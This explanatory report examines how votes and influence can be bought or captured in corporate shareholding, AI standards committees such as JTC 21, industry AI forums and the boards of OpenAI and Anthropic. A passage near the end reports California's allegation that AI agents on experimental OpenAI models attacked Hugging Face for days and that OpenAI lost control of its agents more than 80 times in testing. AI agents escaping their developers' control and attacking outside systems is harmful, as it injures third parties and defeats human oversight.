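One way to buy control of a vote is to buy shares and then hedge them, which means making a second deal that pays out if the shares fall and costs money if they rise. In 2004 the drug company Mylan agreed to buy a competitor, King, at a high price, and Mylan's own shares dropped sharply. The hedge fund Perry owned seven million King shares and wanted the deal to go through. It bought 9.9% of Mylan, which made it the largest shareholder, and hedged all of those shares. Perry could then vote on the purchase without risking anything on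 Mylan's share price, and the more Mylan overpaid, the more Perry stood to gain on its King shares.

Borrowing shares is simpler. Whoever owns a company's shares on a set day, called the record date, can vote them. Someone who borrows shares over that date gets the votes, while the lender still gains or loses if the price changes. In 2002 the hedge fund Laxey Partners owned about 1% of the property company British Land but voted more than 9% of its shares in favour of breaking the company up. It had borrowed almost 42 million shares just before the record date.

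Hu and Black found more than twenty confirmed or rumoured cases, nearly all since 2002, in which voting rights were separated from ownership. They could not estimate how common the practice was, because disclosure rules did not cover most of it.

Christoffersen, Geczy and colleagues (2007) measured the price of a borrowed vote in *Vote Trading and Information Aggregation*. They used US share-lending records from a large custodian bank, which holds shares for other investors, and figures on the amount of lending across the British market. People borrow shares for many reasons, mostly to bet on a fall in the price, but they get the votes only if they hold the shares on a record date. The researchers therefore compared lending on record dates with lending on the surrounding days. The number of shares on loan jumped on record dates. In the US records, which included prices, the cost of borrowing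 did not change, so the average price of a vote was zero.

Even the ordinary cost of borrowing was only roughly 0.1% to 0.2% a year for most shares, so borrowing $10 million worth for one day would cost no more than about $55. An attacker who borrows votes this way also needs a lot of money for a short time, because the borrower has to hand over slightly more than the value of the shares as security, but gets it back.

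The price of zero is not evidence that anyone was capturing companies. Christoffersen and colleagues think many lenders don't know how to vote and are content to let better-informed investors do it. Their data give this some support. Borrowing increased more at companies that were performing badly, particularly when the vote was close, and votes with more borrowing tended to go against management. In Britain, borrowing was lower when shareholders had been warned that a proposal broke good-governance standards, presumably because they then knew how to vote themselves.

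The price of zero is also an average over many votes. A shareholder whose few votes will almost certainly not change the result has little reason to charge for them, just as the committee members in Dal Bó's model have little reason to refuse a dollar. A shareholder who knows their shares will decide the outcome can charge much more.

### What Delaware law allows

Delaware, whose law governs many large US companies, does not ban vote buying outright. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Schreiber v. Carney* (1982), a shareholder challenged a loan by Texas International Airlines. The airline wanted to reorganise through a merger, but Jet Capital, its largest shareholder, had enough votes in one class of shares to block it. The merger would have left Jet Capital facing an estimated $800,000 tax bill. The airline lent Jet Capital $3,335,000 on easy terms so that it could avoid the tax, and Jet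 Capital dropped its opposition.

The judge was certain this was vote buying, which he defined as agreeing to vote as someone else directs in return for a personal benefit. Older Delaware decisions had cancelled bought votes, but those buyers had plainly intended to cheat other shareholders. Here, directors with no ties to Jet Capital had negotiated the loan, and the other shareholders had approved it after full disclosure. The court held that a vote-buying agreement is not automatically illegal. A judge can cancel it, but independent and fully informed shareholders can approve it if its purpose is not to defraud or disenfranchise them, according to LexPlug's *Schreiber v. Carney*.

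The Delaware Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Crown EMAK Partners, LLC v. Kurz* shows what swing votes can cost. Two groups were fighting for control of the board of EMAK, a Los Angeles company. With a weekend left, the group led by Donald Kurz, an EMAK director, had the support of 48.4% of the common shares and needed another 116,325 votes. Kurz agreed to pay a former employee $225,000 for 150,000 shares and the right to vote them. That was $1.50 a share when the market price was about $0.95, so the premium for what looked like control of the board was only about $82,500.

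The judges ruled that this was not improper vote buying. Kurz had paid with his own money and would lose it if EMAK failed, so he had the same interest in its success as any other owner. He still lost the votes, because the employee had agreed with EMAK not to transfer the shares before March 2011.

The court's test is whether the person voting also bears the financial risk, which Perry and Laxey had largely avoided. But Hu and Black pointed out that the traditional law is hard to apply to such investors because it is aimed at sellers who agree to vote as the buyer wishes. An investor who buys shares on the open market and then hedges them has made two ordinary transactions, and nobody has sold a vote. Christoffersen and colleagues cite a 2001 legal review that found courts had not struck down any alleged case of vote buying since Schreiber.

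### The price in a membership body

Delaware's test doesn't transfer well to an association or a standards committee. Membership has no market price that falls after a bad decision, so even an honest member lacks the kind of stake that reassured the judges in Kurz's case. A recruit who joins for one meeting has even less to lose, so any vote that recruit casts is an empty vote in that sense.

Established members are somewhat harder to bribe because they have reputations to protect. Engineers who meet several times a year notice when a colleague suddenly supports a weak proposal, and that colleague may need their help with the next draft. A buyer has to compensate the member for the damage to their reputation, as in the example with the $3,000 penalty. The recruits at the fire-safety meeting had no reputation among the members to lose, which is one reason a company may prefer to bring in new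 voters instead of bribing existing ones.

Repeated dealings can raise the price of a vote, because members who expect to work together for years can retaliate against someone who sells theirs. Repeated dealings can also lower the price, because a company that has done business with a member for years can reward a vote later without making an offer that anyone could produce in court. A member who supplies the company may not need to hear a promise at all, which partly solves the buyer's problem of making a bribe believable.

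Legal liability can cost far more than the votes. By the US Supreme Court's figures, the tripled award against Allied was about a hundred times what the steel companies had spent on recruits. Before the meeting, a slightly less than 1% chance of such a verdict would have doubled the plan's expected cost. The buyer also risks paying for a result that doesn't last. Organisers annulled both the Swedish vote and AFRINIC's June election.

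A rough estimate of the full price of a lasting win is therefore

(cost of the votes + expected legal liability) ÷ chance that the result stands.

In the 300-member body, the 11 recruits cost $27,500. Suppose there is a 5% chance of having to pay $1 million in damages, which adds $50,000, and a 50% chance that someone gets the result annulled. The expected price of a result that stands is then $77,500 ÷ 0.5 = $155,000, more than five times the membership fees. If the decision gives nobody grounds to sue for damages, the price falls to $55,000.

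## How exposed are AI standards committees and industry forums?

JTC 21, the committee that writes Europe's AI standards, is hard to pack because only countries vote there. A company would have to win over national committees one at a time and then get its text past the European Commission. The forums that AI companies founded are much easier to influence because the companies already run them.

### How a European AI standard is made

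The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in May 2023, before the AI Act became law, and amended the request in 2025. National standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France, appoint experts to JTC 21's five working groups, which write the drafts. There the experts speak for themselves and their employers, not for their countries. They decide by consensus, which in standards work means that no important group keeps up its opposition on a serious point.

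A finished draft goes out for a Public Enquiry, in which anyone can comment and the national bodies vote. Normally they vote again on the revised text, in a Formal Vote that gives large countries more weight. Each country decides its position in a national "mirror committee". A company with an office in the country can usually join by paying the national body's membership fee.

A published standard has no legal effect until the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a harmonised standard. Commission officials must first be satisfied that it meets the AI Act's requirements. National governments and the European Parliament can still object after it is cited.

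The first standard to get this far was EN 18286, on how providers of high-risk AI systems should manage quality. High-risk systems could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights, for example in hiring or law enforcement. CEN and CENELEC published the standard in July 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). It took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, more than three years after the original request, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The draft standard on managing risk, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), had only gone out for enquiry in May.

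### Who sits on JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of the experts on the committee. Under their code of conduct, participants are not supposed to reveal who else took part or who the others work for. Even the committee's internal platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, tried to identify the members of JTC 21 by searching LinkedIn for people who mentioned it. The group added others whom colleagues had described as members in posts or conference profiles. Its *Bias baked in* (2025) lists 143 people. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55% of the list. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees on the list.

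The European Commission replied in January 2025 that industry did provide most of the participants, and that this made sense for highly technical work. But a year later, it cited a questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. JTC 21's own inclusiveness group had launched the questionnaire in March 2025. The Commission cited it in answer to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions and had opened an inquiry after Corporate Europe Observatory complained about secrecy and corporate dominance.

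Both counts rely on what people say about themselves. A consultant looking for clients has more reason than a civil servant to advertise committee work on LinkedIn, although Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect a bias. On the questionnaire, a self-employed consultant with corporate clients might tick "independent".

The two results may not conflict. The Commission put the total at more than 200 experts. If there were exactly 200, Corporate Europe Observatory missed 57 of them. Companies and consultancies would then account for 39% of the experts (78 of 200) if they supplied none of the missing 57, and 68% (135 of 200) if they supplied all of them. The Observatory's count is good evidence that companies have a large presence in JTC 21, but it doesn't establish whether they have a majority.

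The European Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration, according to its *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). That finding concerns the Commission's conduct and doesn't establish who the experts work for.

### Attendance is not control

A clear corporate majority in the working groups would help companies shape the text, but it would not give them control of the vote. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standards work for a long time, told Corporate Europe Observatory that drafting often starts with an empty page and a call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy can offer it as the starting point, and everyone else then has to argue for changes.

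An organisation can also gain influence by sending several people to a committee that seeks consensus. One anonymous expert described hearing people from seven countries voice very similar opinions in a meeting, then realising that "they all have the same line manager". When several colleagues make the same objection, it looks like broad opposition, particularly if the minutes record only their names and countries.

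The national mirror committees matter more, because they determine how countries vote. Industry held 30 of the 52 listed places on the Dutch committee and more than half of the places on the French and British committees. Only two of the 89 British members came from civil society. The number of active participants may be smaller still. An officer of one national committee said that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the standards. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations, including Ireland's, which held a JTC 21 plenary in Microsoft's Dublin office in February 2024.

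A head of delegation must present the position the national committee has agreed on. Even if Microsoft could dictate the positions of all three countries, it would control fewer than a tenth of the possible votes, because CEN has 34 national members. It would need many more countries to pass a text, though fewer to block one, especially if they were large. Shrishak said that if he were a big company, he would send his best people to Germany and France and repeat the same message elsewhere.

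The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on managing AI within an organisation, is a rare case that shows how much this influence achieved. According to an expert who sat on both the European and the international committee, large US companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to adopt it as the quality management standard for the AI Act. A Microsoft employee had edited ISO/IEC 42001 and was also JTC 21's editor for the subject.

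The companies didn't get what they wanted. JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, said that ISO/IEC 42001 covers organisations and their processes, whereas the AI Act covers products. The Commission objected that the standard deals with risks to the organisation, while the law deals with risks to people's health, safety and rights. It ruled the standard unsuitable, and JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 instead, but the argument delayed the start of that work by more than a year. Some interviewees suspected that companies caused such delays on purpose to keep decisions at the international level, but they offered no proof.

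The closest allegation to vote buying is that big companies pay consultants to sit on national committees in countries where the companies have no office. Consultants don't have to declare publicly whom they represent. This would be vote buying only if the money depended on how the consultant voted. There is no publicly known, proven case of bought votes at JTC 21 or any other AI oversight body. For JTC 21 this is only mildly reassuring, because outsiders can't see who employs the participants and would struggle to notice a bought vote.

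JTC 21 also has members whose job is to resist corporate influence. The EU funds four organisations to represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment in standards work. They have no vote, but Small Business Standards runs the working group responsible for the quality and risk management standards. The European Commission pays the consumer organisation an average of €1.37 million a year and the trade unions' confederation €366,000, to cover standards on every subject, not just AI. A large AI company could match the confederation's funding by assigning two or three engineers to standards work.

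### Why the EU took some votes away from companies

The EU has a third official standards organisation, ETSI, which works mainly on telecommunications. Companies can join ETSI directly and vote, and those with higher turnover get more votes. In its 2022 standardisation strategy, the Commission complained that some multinationals had acquired more votes than the bodies that represent all of a country's interested parties.

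Later that year, the European Parliament and Council changed the law with *Regulation (EU) 2022/2480* (2022). Since July 2023, when the Commission requests a standard, only national standards bodies may decide whether to accept the request, which new projects it requires, and whether to adopt, revise or withdraw the resulting standard. CEN-CENELEC's *The new EU Reg. 2022/2480 and its impact* (2023) explains that these bodies must come from the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). The British standards body is therefore excluded from these decisions, although it still belongs to CEN.

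Critics of the EU's reform thought the old process worked. *In Support of Market-Driven Standards*, by Bauer, Erixon and colleagues, described the reform as resting on a "belief" that this process favoured multinationals from outside the EU, and warned that the EU's attempt to gain more control over technical standards could damage a valuable system. The warning has some force for AI, because the companies that build the most advanced systems are mostly American or Chinese, and a standard written without them might be hard to apply.

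The Commission left ETSI out of its request for AI standards. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that the EU thought US and Chinese companies had become dominant in ETSI.

The 2022 rule stops a company from winning a final decision with votes it holds in its own name. It does much less to limit companies that work through national committees. A multinational with offices in ten EU countries can join ten mirror committees, whereas a small firm can usually afford only one.

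### The international committee

SC 42 is the AI subcommittee of JTC 1, the joint ISO and IEC committee that handled Microsoft's document format. It works much like JTC 21, with experts drafting standards in working groups and countries voting on them. But its members come from all over the world, and its standards have no automatic legal force in Europe.

They can still reach Europe by another route. CEN-CENELEC says JTC 21's tasks include identifying and adopting international standards, such as those from SC 42. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, more than a third of the standards JTC 21 was developing in late 2024 were highly similar to ISO/IEC standards. The documents named an editor for seven of those ISO/IEC standards, and six of the seven worked for companies.

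At the time, a vice-president of Huawei's research arm chaired SC 42, and employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia led some of its working groups. People who had sat on both committees said that large technology companies dominated SC 42 much more than JTC 21. Europe's consumer and trade union representatives have no automatic right to attend SC 42, and attending both would double their costs.

A company may find it easier to settle the wording in SC 42, the international AI standards committee, and let JTC 21, its European counterpart, copy it. The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, SC 42's standard for AI management systems, shows the limit of this strategy. SC 42's standards often contain recommendations instead of requirements, and European law needs requirements that a company can either meet or fail. Wording that is too vague for the AI Act has to go back to JTC 21, where more of the companies'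 critics take part.

### What was delay worth?

The AI Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most duties on high-risk systems. By late 2025 the standards were far behind schedule, and the Commission proposed starting the duties only after it had confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were ready. The law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the Council and Parliament rejected this mechanism and chose fixed dates.

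| High-risk systems | Original start | Commission's proposal | Final start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in listed areas, such as hiring or policing | 2 August 2026 | 6 months after the Commission confirms that the tools are ready, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| Built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 12 months after that confirmation, and by 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |

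The Commission's version would have rewarded delay in JTC 21, because each month of it could have postponed the duties by a month, up to the final deadline. Legislators removed that incentive by giving every company the longest delay the Commission had proposed. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) cites the late standards and the slow creation of national authorities as reasons for the new dates. The committee's slowness had therefore already helped companies gain 16 months for the first group of systems and 12 for the second.

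Part of that gain may be permanent. A system already on the market when the duties begin has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company launches three high-risk systems a year and would spend €400,000 making each one comply. During the extra 16 months it launches four systems, so it avoids spending 4 × €400,000 = €1.6 million. Keeping two experts on the committee for the same period, at €150,000 a year each, would cost €400,000.

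The real gain could be much smaller. Most AI products change often, and a significant redesign ends the exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A company also could not be sure that its two experts would cause a delay, and any other company could benefit from the delay without paying for it. The calculation is evidence of a motive, but there are also innocent explanations for the delay. For example, JTC 21 was the first committee that had to turn fundamental rights into technical requirements for a European law.

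Now that the dates are fixed, a late standard no longer postpones the law's requirements by itself, and companies will have to meet them in December 2027 even if they have no standard to follow. The lack of a standard would be hardest on small firms, which can't easily pay lawyers to work out what a vague requirement means. It would also hurt some manufacturers of regulated products, which may assess their products without an outside examiner only if they have applied standards or Commission specifications that cover all the AI requirements.

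But legislators have moved the dates once, and a company might reasonably hope they would do so again if important standards were still missing in late 2027. The new law is meant to discourage this by directing the Commission to have support for companies ready in time. The Commission can also write "common specifications", which give the same presumption of compliance as a standard. In February 2026 it told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so at that stage, though it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. If the Commission threatened more firmly to write the specifications itself, stalling would be riskier for companies, because they could lose the text they had helped to draft.

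CEN and CENELEC have tried to speed up their AI standards work in ways that somewhat weaken their own safeguards. In September 2025 their technical boards stopped registering new AI projects unrelated to the Commission's request, according to the *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from ETUC, the European trade union confederation. In October they allowed a draft to skip the Formal Vote if the countries had approved it in the Public Enquiry. They also asked JTC 21 to form a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, as CEN-CENELEC announced.

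Dropping one of the two votes gives opponents one fewer chance to block a standard and removes the countries' last chance to reject changes made after the enquiry. When a small group finishes the draft, a company that wants particular wording has fewer people to persuade, and the most active experts often come from companies that can afford to send them. Several members of the technical committee warned that the measures could undermine consensus, according to the law firm CMS.

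### Forums that belong to their members

The leading AI companies already run the Frontier Model Forum as its members, so they don't need to capture it. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023. A company can't join just by paying a fee, because the forum admits only firms that develop the most advanced models. If the members prefer a weak safety practice, they can recommend it without breaking any rule.

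MLCommons is a nonprofit consortium that publishes benchmarks, standard tests for comparing AI systems and the chips that run them. When it launched in 2020, its board included people from Alibaba, Facebook, Google, Intel and Nvidia, along with a Harvard professor. Several of those companies sell products that MLCommons tests. Their rivalry gives some protection against a biased speed test, since Intel would object to one that unfairly favoured Nvidia, but less against a weak safety test, because all the companies might be happy with an easy one.

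The Linux Foundation, which manages many shared software projects, set up the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. The new foundation looks after software that helps AI agents work with other programs, including the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic developed to connect models to outside tools. In Linux Foundation projects of this kind, a company that pays for top-level membership normally appoints a member of the governing board, while lower-level members share a few elected seats. The fee buys a say over the budget and general policy. Separate technical committees decide what goes into the software, so a company that wants to control the code has to provide engineers as well as money.

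Unlike secret influence, selling board seats openly at least lets everyone see who has paid. But it would be a poor way to choose the directors of a body that was supposed to restrain the buyers. The Agentic AI Foundation mostly maintains software, so a company that dominated it could disadvantage competitors but would not escape any safety rule by doing so.

The greater danger to these forums is that members leave. Suppose six companies share a forum's costs equally and five of them support a demanding safety test. If the sixth leaves, the forum loses a sixth of its income, and the test no longer covers one of the companies it was meant for. The five may weaken the test to keep the sixth, which gives any member an informal veto even if the rules call for a simple majority. A government regulator doesn't have this problem, because companies can't opt out of its rules.

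The risk of an antitrust suit, like those over GARM and the alleged agreement to slow AI development, gives members more reason to leave a forum. A forum is more exposed to such a suit if its members agree on when to release a model or which features to leave out. It can reduce the risk by sharing only research, but then, like the banks' climate alliance, it has less control over its members.

### The Open Source Initiative's disputed election

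The Open Source Initiative (OSI) is a US nonprofit that maintains the most widely accepted definition of open-source software. In October 2024 it published a definition of open-source AI, which requires developers to share detailed information about their training data but doesn't always require them to release the data. Many open-source programmers thought this too lenient. How open source is defined also matters legally, because the EU's AI Act exempts some open-source models from certain duties, although the Act uses its own wording rather than the OSI's.

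The argument carried over into the OSI's board election in early 2025. Bradley Kuhn and Richard Fontana, a former OSI director, ran on a joint platform that included repealing the AI definition. They also wanted to change the agreement that directors sign, which they thought restricted their freedom to disagree with the board in public. Another opponent of the definition, Luke Faraone, did not get onto the ballot after a dispute over the nomination deadline. FOSS Force (2025) argued that the OSI should have restarted the process because it had also told candidates the wrong number of seats.

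After voting closed in its board election, the Open Source Initiative (OSI) told candidates to sign the board agreement before it announced the results. In *I Signed an OSI Board Agreement in Anticipation of Election Results*, Kuhn (2025) wrote that they had 47 hours to do so, that no earlier OSI election had worked this way, and that the demand contradicted what the organisers had told candidates at orientation. Kuhn and Fontana, both candidates, returned signed copies with some of the text struck out.

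The OSI then left three candidates out of the count. According to the OSI's *Announcing the new directors of OSI board* (2025), two had not signed the current agreement and the third, Bentley Hensel, had returned it late. The announcement did not name them. Speaking for the OSI, Tracy Hinds said that Kuhn and Fontana had made themselves ineligible by refusing to sign. According to Open Source Watch's *Open Source Initiative Election*, Hinds added that the agreement had been in place unchanged for five years. Critics started a petition for the full results, and FOSS Force quoted the petition's complaint that the OSI had never counted the votes for the three.

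The OSI could fairly require all its directors to accept the same terms, and someone who crosses out part of a contract has not agreed to all of it. The timing is harder to defend. If signing was a condition of standing for election, the OSI could have asked for signatures before anyone voted, which would have let supporters of Kuhn and Fontana choose someone else. It could also have counted every vote and then declared a winner ineligible.

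Nobody outside the OSI can tell whether the excluded candidates would have won. Even if they had, two directors could not have repealed the AI definition without other directors' support. The members' votes were also formally just recommendations, which the existing board then confirmed. The dispute is therefore weak evidence that outsiders can capture an AI body through an election, and better evidence that a sitting board can keep its critics out by deciding late who is eligible.

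## Who can replace or overrule the boards that govern OpenAI and Anthropic?

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints the directors of OpenAI's commercial company. At Anthropic, a trust elects four of the seven directors, and the co-founders have enough votes to choose the other three. The foundation's directors and the trust's trustees pick their own successors. Neither company has a membership to join, so nobody can pack its board by paying membership fees.

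| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the company's directors | The Foundation's board | The trustees elect four; shareholders elect three, and the founders hold 50.1% of that vote |
| Who can remove them | The Foundation's board | The trustees, for the four they elect |
| Who chooses the Foundation's directors or the trustees | The existing Foundation directors | The existing trustees |
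| Who can change these rules | The Foundation's board, after notifying California's attorney general of the main changes | The founders and employees together |
| Who can enforce them in court | Mainly the attorneys general of California and Delaware | Anthropic itself and large long-term shareholders |

A board can have full legal power over a company and still lose control of it, as OpenAI's did in 2023.

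### Four days in November 2023

OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015 and later set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. The subsidiary's investors, the largest of which was Microsoft, had no vote on the nonprofit's board. On 17 November 2023 four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, without needing anyone else's approval. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

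Altman returned four days later, after an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). More than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. If they had left, the directors would have been in charge of a company with almost no staff. Three of the four directors who had voted against Altman gave up their seats as part of the settlement.

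OpenAI's staff could overrule the board without a lawsuit or a formal vote because they were most of what made the company valuable, and a rich company was ready to hire them. Many also had money at stake, since investors were about to buy employees' shares at an $86 billion valuation.

It is debatable whether this was capture. The directors told the staff very little about their reasons, and an independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about safety. Employees who reject an unexplained decision may be holding a board to account. But the same threat would have worked against directors who had found a real danger and could not discuss it publicly.

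### What OpenAI promised California

In late 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, supervise charities and could have challenged the plan in court. California's Rob Bonta spent a year and a half investigating the original and revised plans and negotiating concessions, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control, and neither attorney general opposed the final version that October.

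Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns special Class N shares in the new company, OpenAI Group PBC. While the Foundation keeps these shares, only its board can appoint the company's directors. This right doesn't depend on the Foundation's financial stake, which Stokel-Walker puts at 26%. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell major assets, issue more Class N shares or, with an exception for some Class B shares, create shares that carry a vote on directors.

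On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board but may attend its meetings.

Bonta's powers are weaker. The Foundation must give him 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission, a material cut in its Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of California. He can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to study the proposal, but he cannot veto it and would have to persuade a judge to block it. Delaware's attorney general also gets advance notice of significant governance changes, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

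The Foundation's directors can still give up control, because the agreement expressly lets them decide whether to part with the Class N shares. They owe a legal duty to the charity's mission, so Bonta could challenge a bad deal, but he would have to act quickly.

OpenAI can't end the agreement without California's written consent, but it can ask for changes. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, told Fortune (2026) that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price, he would not be surprised to see the company ask for changes. OpenAI had filed confidentially for a stock market listing by June 2026, at a valuation of $852 billion, according to *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026).

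### Two boards with mostly the same people

The Foundation is supposed to supervise the company, but nine of its eleven directors also sit on the company's board. Removing a company director by majority vote takes six votes if all eleven take part. Only two directors serve solely on the Foundation's board, so at least four of the six votes would have to come from members of the company's board.

Aprill, a nonprofit law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, considers the 2025 agreement better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants. She also thinks directors who serve on both boards will find it hard "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The agreement requires these directors to take annual training on their separate duties to each board. The company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training.

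The two exceptions are Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026. The agreement had given OpenAI a year to find a second director who would serve only on the Foundation's board. The OpenAI Foundation emphasised Christiano's government experience at the US centre that tests AI models. It also put him on the safety committee and made him a non-voting observer on the company's board.

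*OpenAI Report Card*, an assessment published a year after the agreement, calls the appointment the bare minimum. It suggests OpenAI may have made the appointment for public relations, because it came about six weeks before the deadline and during an uproar over the company's safety practices. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) reported a separate concern that AI companies hire senior officials to influence regulation.

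The critics are right that nine directors can outvote two on anything that goes to the full board. But the appointment may matter more on the safety committee, which is smaller and can stop a release. Under OpenAI's safety framework, Altman or someone he designates ordinarily decides whether to release a model, so the committee has to step in to change the outcome. The full board also decides who serves on the committee. The agreement requires OpenAI to warn Bonta before materially changing the committee's authority, but not before replacing its members.

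### Musk's lawsuit and takeover bid

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI, gave it tens of millions of dollars, left its board in 2018 and later started a competitor, xAI. In 2024 he sued, claiming that OpenAI and Altman had betrayed the charitable purpose for which he had donated. In March 2025 a federal judge denied an injunction to stop the restructuring but offered an early trial.

A month before that ruling, a group of investors led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's control of OpenAI. A bidder can try to take over an ordinary company against its board's wishes by offering to buy shares directly from its shareholders. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so the bid failed when the directors refused it four days later. OpenAI then countersued, calling the offer a sham meant to disrupt its business.

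The bid may still have changed the negotiations. A charity must get a fair price for anything valuable it gives up, and OpenAI was then planning to compensate the nonprofit for losing control. The offer gave the attorneys general a figure to compare with any price OpenAI proposed. In the final deal, the Foundation kept control and received a stake worth about $130 billion at the time. But OpenAI's value had risen since the bid, and former employees and charity groups had also opposed the original plan, so it is hard to say how much Musk influenced the final terms.

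The lawsuit reached trial in 2026 but did not undo the restructuring. In November 2026 the Foundation still had the right to appoint and remove every director of the company. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, documents from the case showed that Altman owned more than $2 billion in stakes across about nine companies that did business with OpenAI. One was the chip maker Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the agreement with California. Altman held Cerebras shares, as did OpenAI's president and another director.

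The critics call this a pattern of self-dealing. The shareholdings alone don't prove that OpenAI made a bad deal, because a board can properly approve such a contract if the directors with a stake in it abstain. But a congressional committee has opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general have asked the financial regulator to look into Altman's dealings. A competitor's lawsuit thus gave public officials information they could use to hold the board to account, but it also led OpenAI to subpoena several of its nonprofit critics.

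### Who can enforce a charity's purpose?

A charity has no owners who could sue its directors, and the public it serves is too large and vague a group to do so. US law therefore relies mainly on state attorneys general to bring these cases. In California, a nonprofit's own directors and officers can also sue, and the attorney general can authorise somebody else to do so. Donors usually can't, unless they kept some right over the gift. Musk had left the board long before he sued, so he had to argue that OpenAI had made commitments to him in return for his money.

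This rule protects charities from the kind of campaign that wore down the Cult Awareness Network, because hostile outsiders can't sue over how a charity pursues its mission. But a breach may go unpunished if the attorney general is too busy, too cautious or too friendly with the directors. Attorneys general in both states are elected, so an election can replace OpenAI's main outside supervisor.

The extent of California's authority over a Delaware nonprofit was also in some doubt. In a letter to Bonta, OpenAI (2025) mentioned opponents' arguments about the scope of his authority and which state's law applied. The October agreement settles part of this, because both sides accepted that a San Francisco court would resolve disputes about the agreement.

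California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026). Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the OpenAI Foundation and the company, but it concerns how OpenAI tested its models, not who controls its boards. Bonta alleges that AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI, for about two and a half days in July 2026, and that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

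Bonta is suing under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and wants penalties and a court order requiring OpenAI to change its conduct. The claims don't depend on whether the Foundation has been faithful to its charitable purpose or on who appoints the directors.

Under the 2025 agreement, OpenAI promised to give Bonta's office timely information and meet with it regularly. Bonta now alleges that the company answered his subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If a court finds this is true, it will be a bad sign for the agreement, because an attorney general can't enforce a charity's duties without knowing what the charity is doing.

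### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust because public benefit corporation law lets directors weigh the public interest but doesn't make them answer to the public, as Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains. The trust holds Class T shares, which carry the right to elect directors but no claim on profits. It could initially elect one of five directors, with a planned increase to three, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The trust's appointees became a majority of the board in April 2026, as the business ethics professor Ewan Kingston noted.

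According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, the trust has no vote on shareholder matters except its own board seats. On everything else, the founders' special Class F share outvotes all the Class A shares, the kind sold to the public. Lichtenberg reported that the filing warns Class A holders they generally can't affect the result of a shareholder vote or the election of directors, "regardless of how they vote".

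The trustees' influence is indirect. The filing denies them any authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). Trustees who think a new model is too dangerous to release can advise the board or replace the directors they elected, but they can't cancel the launch themselves. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit rule giving even the board the final say over such a release. By contrast, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) describes the trust as opaque and able to stop company decisions.

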